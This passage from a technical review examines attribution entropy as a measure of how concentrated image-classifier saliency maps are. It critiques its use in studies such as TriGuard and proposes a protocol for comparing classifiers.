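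To choose between such measures, Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, set out six criteria, four of which come from economists' work on inequality. Bhatt and colleagues' entropy, with its sign reversed so that higher means more concentrated, meets four of the six:

| Criterion | Requirement | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | Moving attribution from a larger value to a smaller one, without swapping their order, lowers concentration | Meets it |
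| Scaling | Multiplying every value by the same positive number changes nothing | Meets it |
| Rising Tide | Adding the same amount to every value lowers concentration, unless all are equal | Meets it |
| Cloning | Adding an exact copy of the whole map changes nothing | Fails, since H rises by ln 2 |
| Bill Gates | Once a value is large enough, raising it further increases concentration | Meets it |
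| Babies | Adding a region with zero attribution increases concentration | Fails, since H stays the same |

Hurley and Rickard's poor results for Shannon entropy don't carry over to attribution entropy. They tested fifteen measures against six criteria, and their table marks Shannon entropy as failing all six. But their version squares the values before computing the shares, and they didn't reverse its sign, so it rises as a map becomes less concentrated. The table also marks it as failing Scaling, which can't be right for the formula they give, because dividing by the total cancels any common factor.

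The Gini index was the only one of the fifteen to meet all six criteria, and Hurley and Rickard recommend it for that reason. *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective* (2025) lists both the Gini index and the newer PQ Index as meeting all six. Subtracting entropy from its maximum also gives a measure that meets them all. This difference, ln N − H, meets Cloning because both terms rise by ln 2, and it meets Babies because only ln N rises. Economists call it the Theil index, and it equals the negative logarithm of the effective fraction, exp(H)/N.

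Failing the two criteria isn't always a fault. Suppose someone adds a black border to a photograph and the border gets no attribution. The number of regions that matter doesn't change, and neither does the effective number, but the Gini index and the effective fraction both indicate a more concentrated map. The effective number is better for counting important regions, while the effective fraction or the Gini index is better for comparing maps with different resolutions. If all the maps have the same number of regions, Cloning and Babies don't apply, and entropy meets all the other criteria.

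## What attribution entropy measures and what it misses

Attribution entropy measures how evenly a map divides its absolute attribution among pixels or regions. Because the formula uses only the size of each share, separate evidence is needed for each of the other things people use entropy to judge: where the attribution lies, how noisy or readable a map is, and how much of the image the classifier needs.

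### Where the attribution lies

Entropy is a sum with one term per pixel, so shuffling a map's pixels leaves its entropy unchanged, even if the result looks like salt-and-pepper noise. Myana and colleagues point out that the same is true of histogram entropy and the Gini index. Yet *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) uses the entropy of a map's values to describe their spatial distribution. In its example maps, low entropy goes with compact bright areas, but scattering the same values across the picture would not change the entropy.

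Averaging the map over blocks before computing entropy makes the result depend on how the attribution is arranged. Suppose a map of 16 by 16 pixels has 64 pixels with equal attribution and zeros elsewhere. Its effective number is 64 whether those pixels form one 8 by 8 square or are evenly scattered. Averaging over blocks of 4 by 4 pixels leaves 16 values. If the square lines up with the blocks, it fills four of them and the effective number is 4. The scattered pixels give every block the same average, so their effective number is 16. The effective fraction of the picture stays at 25% for the square but rises from 25% to 100% for the scattered pixels.

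*Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (2026) uses this approach on CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions, and on versions of it trained to withstand tiny changes to the picture designed to cause errors. Averaging changed the attributions of these robust versions more than those of standard CLIP, which the paper interprets as a structural difference between their maps. The result depends on block size. It also depends on whether the user takes absolute values before averaging, because otherwise positive and negative attributions within a block cancel.

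Mesgari and colleagues measure arrangement directly. Their compactness score, which was almost the same for Integrated Gradients (IG) and GradientSHAP, takes four steps:

1. Take absolute values and keep the strongest 20% of the pixels.
2. Draw the smallest convex outline around these n pixels and measure its area A.
3. Join the pixels with the shortest possible set of straight lines, called a minimum spanning tree, and measure its total length L.
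4. Multiply n/L by 1/√A and scale the result by a constant.

If four equally important pixels lie at the corners of a square with sides of 1, the area is 1, the tree length is 3, and the score before scaling is 4/3. If the square is ten times as wide, the area is 100, the tree length is 30, and the score is 100 times lower. The entropy is ln 4 in both cases.

On 250 photographs, more compact maps generally had lower entropy and a higher Gini index. To show that compactness adds information, Mesgari and colleagues present two maps with compactness scores of 161 and 125 but almost the same number of pixels above a small threshold, 50,172 and 50,176. This example is weaker than it looks because the pictures have only 50,176 pixels, so nearly any two finely detailed maps would match on that count. Mesgari and colleagues also report smaller differences in compactness between maps with similar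 entropy or Gini index.

The compactness score does not account for how much attribution each selected pixel has, and it favours blobs. In one experiment, Mesgari and colleagues used a version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) that spreads credit evenly within the network's lowest layers. The score peaked when ten layers did this, but the researchers, judging by eye, preferred the map with about one such layer.

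### How noisy the map is

Even weak noise can raise entropy considerably if it covers the whole image. Suppose 500 pixels in a 50,176-pixel map share all the attribution equally. If noise then gives every other pixel 1% as much as each of those 500, the background holds about half of the total, and the effective number of pixels rises from 500 to about 9,900. Entropy therefore seems like a natural test for noise.

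Myana and colleagues examined that idea in an appendix to their paper. On six image networks, they compared IG, SmoothGrad, three existing variants of IG, and their own variant, Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients (ERIG). To estimate noise, they passed a 3 by 3 filter with rows (1, −2, 1), (−2, 4, −2) and (1, −2, 1) over each map. The filter gives zero where the attribution is constant or changes steadily, so its output mostly reflects fluctuations between neighbouring pixels. The average squared output, divided by 36, estimates the variance of the noise. A second estimator cuts the map into patches and separates their common patterns from the random remainder.

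Across the 36 combinations of method and network, the rank correlation between low entropy and low noise was 0.66 with the first estimator and 0.65 with the second. Without ERIG, the correlations fell to 0.43 and 0.42, respectively. Myana and colleagues conclude that concentration may be a by-product of removing noise but doesn't measure it.

Unlike entropy, the noise estimates depend on the overall size of the attributions. Multiplying a map by 10 multiplies its estimated noise variance by 100 but leaves its entropy unchanged. Some of the disagreement could therefore come from some methods producing larger attributions than others. The noise estimates correlated strongly (0.91 to 0.93) with two measures of how much a map changes when the image changes slightly, but those measures also depend on the size of the attributions. For a third measure, which uses relative changes, the correlations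 were only 0.52 and 0.55, or 0.17 and 0.23 without ERIG.

The entropies are also unusual. Myana and colleagues converted each map to a greyscale picture with 256 brightness levels, then calculated the entropy of the grey values. IG, SmoothGrad and two of the IG variants had normalised entropies between 0.9965 and 0.9984 on every network. If these were entropies of absolute attributions, the maps would be more even than random noise, which has a normalised entropy of 0.974.

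The greyscale conversion probably explains this, although the paper doesn't discuss it. If a map has positive and negative values, the conversion may turn zero into mid-grey. Unimportant pixels then have substantial brightness, so all the pixels' shares become almost equal. For example, grey values with a mean of 128 and a standard deviation of 27 give a normalised entropy of 0.998.

The other two methods, ERIG and IDGI (a variant that weights pixels by their squared gradients), fit this explanation. Both multiply changes in the score by weights that are never negative, so most of their attributions should have the same sign, which leaves the weakest pixels close to black. Their normalised entropies ranged from 0.82 to 0.94. The gap between the two groups may reflect the signs of the attributions as much as their concentration. The correlations with noise apply to the entropy of these greyscale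 pictures, and could be different for Bhatt and colleagues' measure, which uses absolute values.

The same experiment shows that low entropy can accompany both good and bad localisation. ERIG had the lowest entropy on all six networks, and its maps overlapped most with the labelled objects. IDGI had the second-lowest entropy on all six, but the smallest overlap. Overlap, the shared area divided by the combined area, was 0.16 for ERIG, 0.08 for IG and 0.02 for IDGI on a 101-layer network. Myana and colleagues say that IDGI concentrates its attribution in a few extreme pixels caused by irregular gradients.

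The overlap score can be low even if all of those pixels lie inside the object. Myana and colleagues rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1 and kept the pixels above a series of thresholds, starting at 0.05. A few extreme values can leave almost every other pixel below that threshold. If only 100 pixels remain, all inside an object of 10,000 pixels, the overlap is 0.01. IDGI's low score does show that its maps fail to cover the object, so low entropy can't be taken as a sign of good coverage.

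### How good the map is overall

Maess and colleagues argue for a broader reading of entropy. They consider a method good if its maps are stable, meaning free of erratic noise, and sensitive, meaning different for different classes. To measure both, they build a table in which each column is the map for one class, divided by its sum. The table's singular values, σ1, σ2 and so on from largest to smallest, show how strongly it amplifies different patterns. Stability is 1/σ1, and sensitivity is √(σ1² + σ2² + …). Their product is the measure on which Shapley sampling narrowly beat IG for digits, and it equals 1 if every class has the same map.

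Maess and colleagues then varied γ, the LRP setting that controls how strongly the method favours positive contributions. A low γ produced noisy maps, and a high γ produced smooth maps that hardly differed between classes. Entropy was lowest at intermediate values, because both extremes spread attribution over many pixels. They therefore call entropy "a fairly holistic measure of explanation quality".

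The settings that gave the best results make the case look weaker:

| Method and data | Best by stability × sensitivity | Best by pixel flipping | Lowest entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, digits | γ = 0.04 | γ = 0.07 | γ = 0.10 |
| LRP, photographs | γ = 0.04 | γ = 0.3 | γ = 0.3 |
| SmoothGrad, digits | noise 0.32 | noise 0.32 | noise 0.03 |
| SmoothGrad, photographs | noise 0.32 | noise 0.1 | noise 0.03 |

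For LRP on photographs, entropy was lowest at γ = 0.3, the value Maess and colleagues use to illustrate a map with low sensitivity to the class. For SmoothGrad, entropy was lowest with the least smoothing, although they describe those maps as highly unstable. More smoothing was better by the other two measures, though on digits the product of stability and sensitivity hardly changed with the noise level.

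Maess and colleagues trace the SmoothGrad result to the step that divides each attribution by the total. A few very strong pixels can take such a large share that the noise elsewhere hardly counts. For example, a 224 by 224 map of pure noise has an effective number of about 37,800 pixels. If one pixel grows until it holds half of the total, the effective number drops to about 390, even though the noise in the other 50,175 pixels is unchanged. Checking the top-one share alongside the entropy would reveal this case.

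### How much of the picture the classifier relies on

The effective number of features depends on the attribution method, so it is not a count of the pixels a classifier needs. In Maess and colleagues' test on handwritten digits, the median entropy was 4.60 for both IG and Shapley sampling and 5.80 for SmoothGrad, which correspond to effective numbers of about 100 and 330 pixels. All three methods explained the same network on the same 100 digits, so the difference can't come from what the network relies on.

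Much of it may come from the reference image. Maess and colleagues used black for both IG and Shapley sampling, and the digits are white on black. With that reference, neither method gives black pixels any credit, because they don't differ from it. If a digit has K inked pixels, meaning pixels that aren't black, at most K pixels can have a share of the attribution, and therefore:

H ≤ ln K

SmoothGrad averages plain gradients without multiplying them by pixel values, so all 784 pixels of a digit image can get attribution. Its entropy is therefore at most ln 784, or 6.66. According to *THE MNIST DATABASE*, the dataset's description page, each digit fits into a 20 by 20 pixel box inside the 28 by 28 image. K is therefore at most 400, which limits the entropy of IG and Shapley sampling to ln 400, or 5.99.

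That limit is 0.67 lower than SmoothGrad's, while the gap between the measured entropies is 1.20. If the methods spread attribution equally evenly over the pixels available to them, the black reference would explain at least 56% of the gap. It could explain more, because a digit's strokes don't fill the box. With 236 inked pixels, the limit is 1.20 lower than SmoothGrad's, enough to explain the whole gap. With 150, it is 1.65 lower.

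This calculation shows only that the reference could explain the difference in entropy. SmoothGrad's maps might also be more spread out within the strokes, which could be tested by recalculating its entropy using only the inked pixels. Another test is to run IG with a mid-grey reference, which differs from both black and white pixels, so nearly all of them can receive credit.

Even with a suitable reference, the effective number doesn't show how the classifier combines its evidence. The table below compares the four-region classifier with two others. For the image (1, 1, 1, 0) and a black reference, all three have a score of 6, and SHAP and IG give the map (2, 2, 2, 0) for each.

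| Class score | Effective number | Drop when region 1 turns black | Drop when regions 1 and 2 turn black |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4·min(x1 + x2, 1) + 2·x3 + 2·x4 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 2·x1 + 2·x2 + 2·x3 + 2·x4 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 4·x1·x2 + 2·x3 + 2·x4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The first classifier needs only one wheel of the bicycle, either one, while the second adds up the evidence from both and the third needs both. If something covers one wheel, the first keeps its full score and the third loses two thirds of its score. All three have the same attribution entropy, so a user can't use it to predict which classifier would keep more of its score when a bicycle is partly hidden.

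### Whether the map is correct

Entropy doesn't measure how well a map matches the classifier's behavior or the objects in the picture. Suppose a watermark covers 2% of a photograph and a dog covers 30%. A map that spreads its attribution evenly over the watermark has much lower entropy than one that spreads it evenly over the dog, even if the network ignores the watermark. The watermark experiment with cats and dogs showed that maps can highlight a logo that the network never learned to use.

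The opposite problem arises when a class fills most of the image, as forest or farmland often does in the overhead images that Klotz and colleagues studied. Complexity measures are based on the assumption that a simpler explanation uses fewer pixels, but an accurate map of a forest may need to cover nearly the whole image. If the attribution is spread evenly over that area, the map's entropy is close to the maximum.

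Klotz and colleagues give the example of an image that consists almost entirely of forest. They produced one map by covering parts of the image. It highlighted the forest fairly evenly and had a Gini index of 0.08. An LRP map focused on a small area and had a Gini index of 0.47, so it counted as the better explanation, although they call it misleading.

The example supports their objection to treating concentration as quality, but it doesn't show which map is right. A network might recognise a forest from one small patch with a distinctive texture, and the covering method couldn't isolate that patch. Klotz and colleagues used a window of 50 by 50 pixels on images of 120 by 120 pixels and averaged the results wherever windows overlapped, which smooths the map.

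Klotz and colleagues also tested the reliability of ten measures by adding noise to the images or to the networks' weights. A reliable measure should give similar scores if the noise leaves the predicted class unchanged and different scores if the noise changes it. On a reliability scale from 0 to 1, entropy got 0.63, the fourth-highest result, and the Gini index got 0.57. The best measure, which tracks how much a map changes after small changes to the image, got 0.79.

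Entropy lost points partly because it often changed little when the predicted class changed. This seems reasonable for a measure of concentration, because the map for a wrong class can be as concentrated as the map for the right one. A normal entropy therefore doesn't guarantee that the network still works properly.

Entropy distinguished maps of random numbers from the maps that real methods produced. On a scale where higher values mean less complexity, the random maps scored between 0.00 and 0.03 on all three sets of images, and every real method scored at least 0.20. But the ranking of the real methods depended on the concentration measure. On satellite images from ten European countries, the covering method ranked first of five by entropy and last by the Gini index.

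### Whether people find the map useful

The most direct test of readability is whether a map helps someone understand the classifier. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) reports such a test with 1,150 participants. In each of three sessions, participants saw five pictures with the network's predictions and, in most groups, attribution maps. They then predicted the network's answers for seven new pictures without maps. The paper defines a method's usefulness as the participants' accuracy relative to that of a group trained without maps.

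In the first task, a network told huskies from wolves by the image backgrounds. Grad-CAM was the most useful method, with a score of 1.34, compared with 1.20 for SmoothGrad and 1.06 for the plain gradient. In the second task, on two families of leaves, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad tied for the highest score, 1.13. The third task used two species of fox that the network often confused, and no method helped.

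Colin and colleagues measured the complexity of the maps by how well they compressed as JPEG files. Simpler maps were clearly more useful in the husky task, but the results for leaves were inconclusive. Complexity couldn't explain the failure on foxes, because those maps were about as complex as the others. Each result, including the clear one for huskies, is based on only six data points, one per method.

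JPEG size also depends on how pixels are arranged, while attribution entropy doesn't. Shuffling the pixels of a smooth patch makes the file larger but leaves the entropy unchanged. If people benefit from smooth, connected shapes, JPEG size could predict usefulness where entropy doesn't. SmoothGrad is a reason to be cautious about treating low entropy as a sign of usefulness. It was the only method that helped significantly in both the husky and leaf tasks, yet its maps had much higher entropy than IG's in Maess and colleagues' test on digits. This comparison is only suggestive because the networks and settings differed.

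Evidence about measures closer to entropy is also discouraging. *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (2024) compared people's ratings of attribution maps with the Gini index of the absolute attributions and found no significant correlation. *Eye of the Beholder* (2025), which studied charts rather than attribution maps, found no correlation between standard measures of image complexity and how complex people found the charts. Mesgari and colleagues designed their compactness score to capture how legible a map is, but have not yet tested it with users.

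Colin and colleagues suggest a different reason why maps fail to help. A map shows which parts of an image affect the network's output, but not which features the network detects there. If both species of fox have highlighted ears, a person still doesn't know whether the network responds to their shape, size or colour. In Colin and colleagues' data, maps were less useful when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked more alike. Concentrating the attribution on fewer pixels of the ear would lower the entropy without showing which feature matters.

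## Using attribution entropy to compare and train classifiers

Some researchers use attribution entropy to compare whole classifiers, and some add an entropy term to training, hoping to get more focused explanations. Mahato, Poudel and Dhungana (2025) do both in *TriGuard*. They trained five network architectures on each of three datasets, MNIST (digits), FashionMNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs), with five passes through the data each time. That makes 15 combinations, which matches their main table, although their text mentions 18.

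For each network they report the entropy of its Integrated Gradients (IG) maps, its resistance to small harmful changes to the image, and a new measure called drift. Drift is the straight-line distance between two IG maps of the same image, one with an all-zero reference and one with a blurred copy of the image as the reference. They also add a penalty to the ordinary training loss L:

L_total = L + λ · H(|∂L/∂x|)

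Here H is the entropy of the absolute loss gradients, normalised to sum to 1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training minimises the total, so the penalty should make these gradients more concentrated.

Mahato and colleagues mainly conclude that CIFAR-10 networks have more diffuse maps, that more focused maps may be slightly more stable, and that the penalty reduces drift without lowering accuracy. Their own tables weaken the first conclusion and give little support to the other two.

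### Checking TriGuard's conclusions

The smallest network has an entropy of 7.40 on CIFAR-10 and 6.06 on FashionMNIST. The maximum possible entropy is also higher on CIFAR-10, because its pictures have 3,072 input values and FashionMNIST pictures have 784. Divided by their maximum values, ln 3072 and ln 784, the entropies are 0.92 and 0.91. The effective fractions of the input are 53% and 55%, so FashionMNIST is slightly higher by that measure. Averaged over all five architectures, a gap in normalised entropy remains (0.92 against 0.85), but it is much smaller than the gap in raw entropy.

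Entropy and drift have a correlation of −0.22, so networks with more spread-out maps tend to have less drift. Mahato and colleagues mistakenly interpret this correlation as a sign that focused maps are more stable. With only 15 networks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.66 to 0.33, so the data don't establish a relationship in either direction.

Drift is also a questionable measure of stability. Doubling every class score doubles the drift but leaves the labels and the entropy of a logit map unchanged. Two maps with different references should also differ, because each explains the change in score from its own reference. For the four-region image (1, 1, 1, 0), IG gives (2, 2, 2, 0) from black and (0, 0, 0.5, −1.5) from the heavy blur, so the drift is 3.5. Even the linear score 2·x1 + 2·x2 + 2·x3 + 2·x4 has a drift of 3, although its gradient is the same everywhere.

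The effect of the penalty looks impressive in a test of the smallest network on MNIST:

| Penalty strength λ | Accuracy | Drift | Entropy | Effective number of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.51% | 16.64 | 4.47 | 87 |
| 0.01 | 98.43% | 5.83 | 5.09 | 162 |
| 0.05 | 98.51% | 2.48 | 5.13 | 169 |
| 0.10 | 97.92% | 1.73 | 5.29 | 198 |

Drift falls steeply, but entropy rises, even though the penalty increases with entropy. The penalty measures the entropy of the loss gradient at the image itself, while the table gives the entropy of IG maps, which also reflect gradients elsewhere on the path. A network that saturates can lower the entropy of its loss gradient without lowering that of its IG maps. Suppose training turned the plain sum into the four-region classifier, 4·min(x1 + x2, 1) + 2·x3 + 2·x4. With a single rival class whose score is always 0, the loss gradient has the same shares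 as the score gradient, so its effective number would fall from 4 to 2. The effective number for IG from black would stay at 3. This example shows how the two entropies can diverge, but it doesn't explain why IG entropy rose in this experiment.

The table's drift value without the penalty is also in doubt, because another table lists 2.93 instead of 16.64 for the same network and dataset. A penalty of 0.05 cuts drift by 85% if 16.64 is right, but by 15% if 2.93 is right. The two values may come from separate training runs, but then runs differ by more than most of the effects in the paper.

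Twelve combinations appear both with and without the penalty. With it, drift and entropy each rise in six combinations and fall in the other six. Entropy changes by only 0.01 on average. Average drift falls by 0.54, but nearly all of that comes from one network on FashionMNIST, whose drift drops from 17.03 to 10.95. Nine networks pass the main robustness check, down from ten. Accuracy changes range from −7.3 to +13.5 percentage points, which suggests that five passes left some networks far from fully trained.

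The correlation of −0.45 between entropy and adversarial error, the error rate on images altered to fool the network, is also hard to interpret because the adversarial error column may contain accuracy instead. Several CIFAR-10 networks have a value of 0.00%, although ordinary networks usually fail on almost every image under attacks this strong, and the experimental protocol lists accuracy under attack. If the column does contain accuracy, more diffuse maps would go with less robust networks rather than more robust ones.

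### Adversarial training and sparser maps

There is better evidence that another kind of training makes maps more concentrated. Adversarial training replaces each training image with the version that fools the network most, within a limit ε on how much each pixel may change. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, compared it with ordinary training and with an L1 penalty, which charges the network for the total absolute size of its weights. They measured concentration with the Gini index, which rises as maps become sparser:

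| Dataset | Map | Gini rise, adversarial training | Gini rise, L1 penalty | Accuracy lost (adversarial / L1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | IG | 0.06 | 0.004 | 0.8% / 0.4% |
| MNIST | DeepSHAP | 0.06 | 0.007 | 0.8% / 0.4% |
| FashionMNIST | IG | 0.06 | 0.008 | 4.7% / 3.4% |
| FashionMNIST | DeepSHAP | 0.08 | 0.003 | 4.7% / 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | IG | 0.081 | 0.022 | 0.57% / 1.51% |

If some of a map's pixels share the attribution equally and the rest have none, a rise of 0.06 means that 6% of all pixels, or about 47 of MNIST's 784, lose their attribution. The effect appears on all three image datasets, but the loss of accuracy on FashionMNIST is not negligible.

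Chalasani and colleagues explain the effect for one-layer networks. If the correct label y is 1 or −1 and the score is a weighted sum Σ w_i·x_i, the worst permitted change to the input lowers y·Σ w_i·x_i by ε·Σ|w_i|. Larger weights make this drop larger, so a feature has to be useful enough to justify its weight. The strength of feature i here means the average of y·x_i. If a feature is independent of the others within each class and has a small weight of the right sign, a training step changes that weight, on average, in proportion to the feature's strength minus ε. With ε = 0.1, a feature of strength 0.5 gains weight while one of strength 0.05 loses it. In a one-layer network, weights near zero also mean IG values near zero.

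In the same setting, they prove that the adversarial loss equals the ordinary loss plus a penalty for unstable explanations. The penalty is the sum of the absolute IG values of the loss between the image and whichever permitted altered copy makes that sum largest. Adversarial training therefore encourages both concentrated and stable explanations, as TriGuard aims to do, at least for one-layer networks.

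The evidence for deep networks is only experimental. For one-layer models on tabular data, the L1 penalty makes maps almost as sparse as adversarial training does. It has a much smaller effect on image networks, so sparse weights probably don't fully explain the sparsity of their maps. The experiment also doesn't show that adversarially trained networks need fewer pixels, because their gradients might just have less background noise.

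### Choosing between trained classifiers

Developers often have to choose between networks with similar accuracy. In *Explain To Me*, Crum, Tinsley and colleagues (2023) propose the average entropy of a network's saliency maps as one of five criteria for this choice, on the assumption that well-trained networks focus on the relevant object. They tested detectors of computer-generated faces on 4,000 real and 4,000 synthetic pictures. They computed the entropy of 7 by 7 Grad-CAM maps and divided it by its maximum possible value. They did this before enlarging the maps, which avoids the artificial increase in entropy caused by resizing.

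Half of the detectors had ordinary training. The others had human-guided training, which penalises a network when its map differs from the regions that people marked as important. The table sets each detector's entropy beside its AUROC (0.5 is guessing):

| Detector | Normalised entropy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, ordinary training | 0.894 | 0.68 |
| ResNet, ordinary training | 0.875 | 0.54 |
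| ResNet, human-guided | 0.859 | 0.63 |
| DenseNet, human-guided | 0.813 | 0.68 |

Choosing the model with the lowest entropy would give one of the two best detectors. But between the two models with ordinary training, it would give the ResNet, which barely beats guessing. The human-guided DenseNet's entropy is also low partly because its training directly shaped where its maps could be bright.

Crum and colleagues tested the detectors by blurring the image regions that the maps highlighted. This lowered the DenseNets' AUROC from 0.68 to 0.44 with ordinary training and to 0.52 with human guidance. The human-guided ResNet performed about as well as before, although its maps were more concentrated than the ordinary DenseNet's. It evidently didn't need the fine detail in the blurred regions.

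Entropy also depends on how long a network trains. *You May Be Running the Wrong Inception Crop* (2026) computed the average entropy of gradient maps for 450 ImageNet training runs, using 50,000 validation images. Runs with larger training budgets tended to have lower entropy. If a new architecture is trained for longer than an old one, a difference in their entropy may therefore be due to training length rather than architecture.

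*Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) addresses part of this problem by comparing networks at matched accuracy. Shallower networks had slightly higher entropy, but the paper calls the effect small and leaves a more controlled study for later. Its maps record how much the probability of the correct class drops when noise covers a small window. The paper shifts each map so that its lowest value is zero before computing entropy. Like min-max scaling, this shift can give unimportant regions a share of the attribution, so some of the difference in entropy between networks could come from negative values in their maps.

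### Scoring explanation methods and detecting attacks

Two other uses sound like applications of attribution entropy but rely on different quantities. One is the entropy-based version of the randomisation test. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, score an attribution method as follows:

score = (entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

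They expect a random network to produce a less informative map, so they treat a higher score as better. They use histogram entropy, which keeps the signs of the attributions, and this choice can change the sign of the score. In the earlier example of new top-layer weights for the four-region classifier, the SHAP map from black changed from (2, 2, 2, 0) to (−0.5, −0.5, 3, 0). With one bin per distinct value, the histogram entropy rises from 0.56 to 1.04, a score of 0.85. The attribution entropy falls from 1.10 to 0.74, a score of −0.33, although the SHAP map is correct for both sets of weights.

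Hedström and colleagues tested ten attribution methods on four combinations of network and dataset, and no method was consistently best. Guided Backprop, which did badly in the original randomisation test, ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. A map of random numbers, which should always come last, sometimes ranked slightly above Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad. The new test scored higher for reliability than the original in 12 of 16 settings, though often by less than the variation between repetitions. Its scores were between 0.55 and 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it seems more useful as one check among several than as a way to rank methods.

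The other use is detecting adversarial inputs, pictures that an attacker has altered slightly to fool a network. *ML-LOO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) masks one input value at a time and records how much the probability of the predicted class drops. It measures the spread of these drops by the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Adversarial inputs near the boundary between two classes typically have a larger spread than normal pictures.

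This difference is in the size of the attributions, which does not affect entropy. The attributions (0.02, 0.01, 0.01, 0) and (0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0) have the same entropy, but the second set has ten times the interquartile range. Low confidence is a likely reason for the larger spread, because small changes to an image then move the probability more.

This explanation also fits the method's main weakness, which is that the spread at the output fails to detect adversarial inputs that the network labels with high confidence. Yang, Chen and colleagues therefore added the same measurement for units in the middle of the network and trained a simple classifier on the results. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, this version detected over 95% of the adversarial inputs from most attacks. For one attack with varying confidence, it detected 59%, compared with 19% to 28% for three rival detectors. These results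 support using attributions to detect attacks, but they don't provide evidence that entropy would work.

### A protocol for comparing two classifiers

Most of the problems above come from comparing networks that differ in more than the property of interest. A fairer comparison of two types of classifier could proceed as follows:

1. Use the same test images for both, and keep those that both classify correctly with similar confidence.
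2. Explain the score of the same class with the same attribution method, reference image and number of steps.
3. Sum the attributions within the same regions, take absolute values, compute the entropy and divide it by ln N.
4. For each image, subtract one classifier's entropy from the other's.
5. Train each type of classifier several times, with equal training budgets, and compare the averages of the individual networks.
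6. Repeat the comparison with a second attribution method.

Users should calibrate both networks before matching their confidence, because halving all of a network's class scores makes it less confident without changing the entropy of its logit maps. In a calibrated network, about 80% of the labels are correct among pictures with a stated probability of 80%. Matching on confidence also excludes the pictures on which the classifiers differ most, so the excluded pictures are worth reporting separately.

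Subtracting the classifiers' entropies image by image removes the variation between easy and cluttered pictures, but a large test set can't replace repeated training. In the face study, the two DenseNets differ by 0.081 in normalised entropy. Even without pairing, this is about 50 standard errors if the 8,000 pictures are the only source of uncertainty. But that precision applies only to those two trained networks, and the difference could change with new starting weights, which can alter maps considerably.

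For a claim about a training method, each network counts as one observation. With three networks per type, there are 20 ways to divide the six results into two groups of three. Even if all three results of one type are lower than all three of the other, a two-sided permutation test gives a p-value of 2/20, or 0.10. The p-value can be as low as 0.03 with four networks per type and 0.008 with five. Five per type seems a reasonable minimum if training that many is practical.

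The second attribution method should differ substantially from the first, such as a region-based SHAP method alongside IG. If the entropy difference changes sign between methods, it reflects the methods more than the classifiers. A second measure of concentration is useful for the same reason. Myana and colleagues found that the Gini index gave good scores to maps with a few extreme values even when the background flickered, while entropy favoured maps with a quiet background. Region size can also matter, as *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* found for standard and robust networks, so it is best to try more than one size.

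### How few features hold the prediction

Even a careful comparison of entropies describes only maps. To find out how much of the picture a classifier needs, users can keep the top-ranked features, change the rest and see whether the prediction holds. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, turn this into a number called effective complexity:

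k* = the smallest k for which the expected loss stays below a tolerance when the top k features are fixed and the others vary

In one test, a network assigned a topic to a news excerpt of 25 words. All three attribution methods gave every word some importance, so counting nonzero attributions gave 25 for each method. The effective complexity was 17 words for the plain gradient, 13 for gradient times input and 6 for IG. With those words held fixed and the others replaced by random ones, the network kept its original label in 77%, 75% and 76% of cases, respectively, so the 6 words chosen by IG preserved the label about as often as the 17 chosen by the plain gradient.

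The example also shows a limitation, since one network and one excerpt produced three different values. A bad ranking puts unnecessary features ahead of necessary ones, so effective complexity is an upper limit on how many features the classifier needs at that tolerance. When comparing classifiers, it makes sense to try several rankings for each image and use the smallest value.

The test can separate classifiers that entropy can't. Suppose a picture counts as a bicycle if its score exceeds 3, and the test blacks out every region it doesn't keep. The three classifiers from the previous section share the SHAP map (2, 2, 2, 0) for the image (1, 1, 1, 0). Regions 1 to 3 are tied, so the last column averages over their possible orders:

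| Class score | Effective number from entropy | Regions needed to keep the label |
|---|---|---|
| 4·min(x1 + x2, 1) + 2·x3 + 2·x4 | 3 | 1.3 |
| 2·x1 + 2·x2 + 2·x3 + 2·x4 | 3 | 2 |
| 4·x1·x2 + 2·x3 + 2·x4 | 3 | 2.7 |

The first classifier can still assign the same label from a single wheel. The second needs any two of the three bright regions, and the third needs both wheels.

Experiments with vision transformers, networks that process a picture as a set of patches, suggest that entropy is also a poor substitute for such a test in practice. *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (2026) showed pictures to a network a few patches at a time, starting where its attention was strongest. Pictures with high-entropy attention maps needed slightly more steps on average, but some needed only a few, and some with low entropy needed many. The researchers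 had expected entropy to reliably predict how many patches the network would need. Attention maps are not attribution maps, so this is only indirect evidence about IG or SHAP.

*DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explanations of models that read documents, computes entropy and effective complexity over groups of features and divides effective complexity by the number of groups. For photographs, effective complexity also depends on what replaces the hidden regions, just as the results of deletion and insertion tests do. Patches from other photographs come closer to the original definition than a black fill because they let the hidden regions vary. The user also has to choose a tolerance, such as keeping the label in 95% of the altered pictures, and should use the same one for both classifiers.
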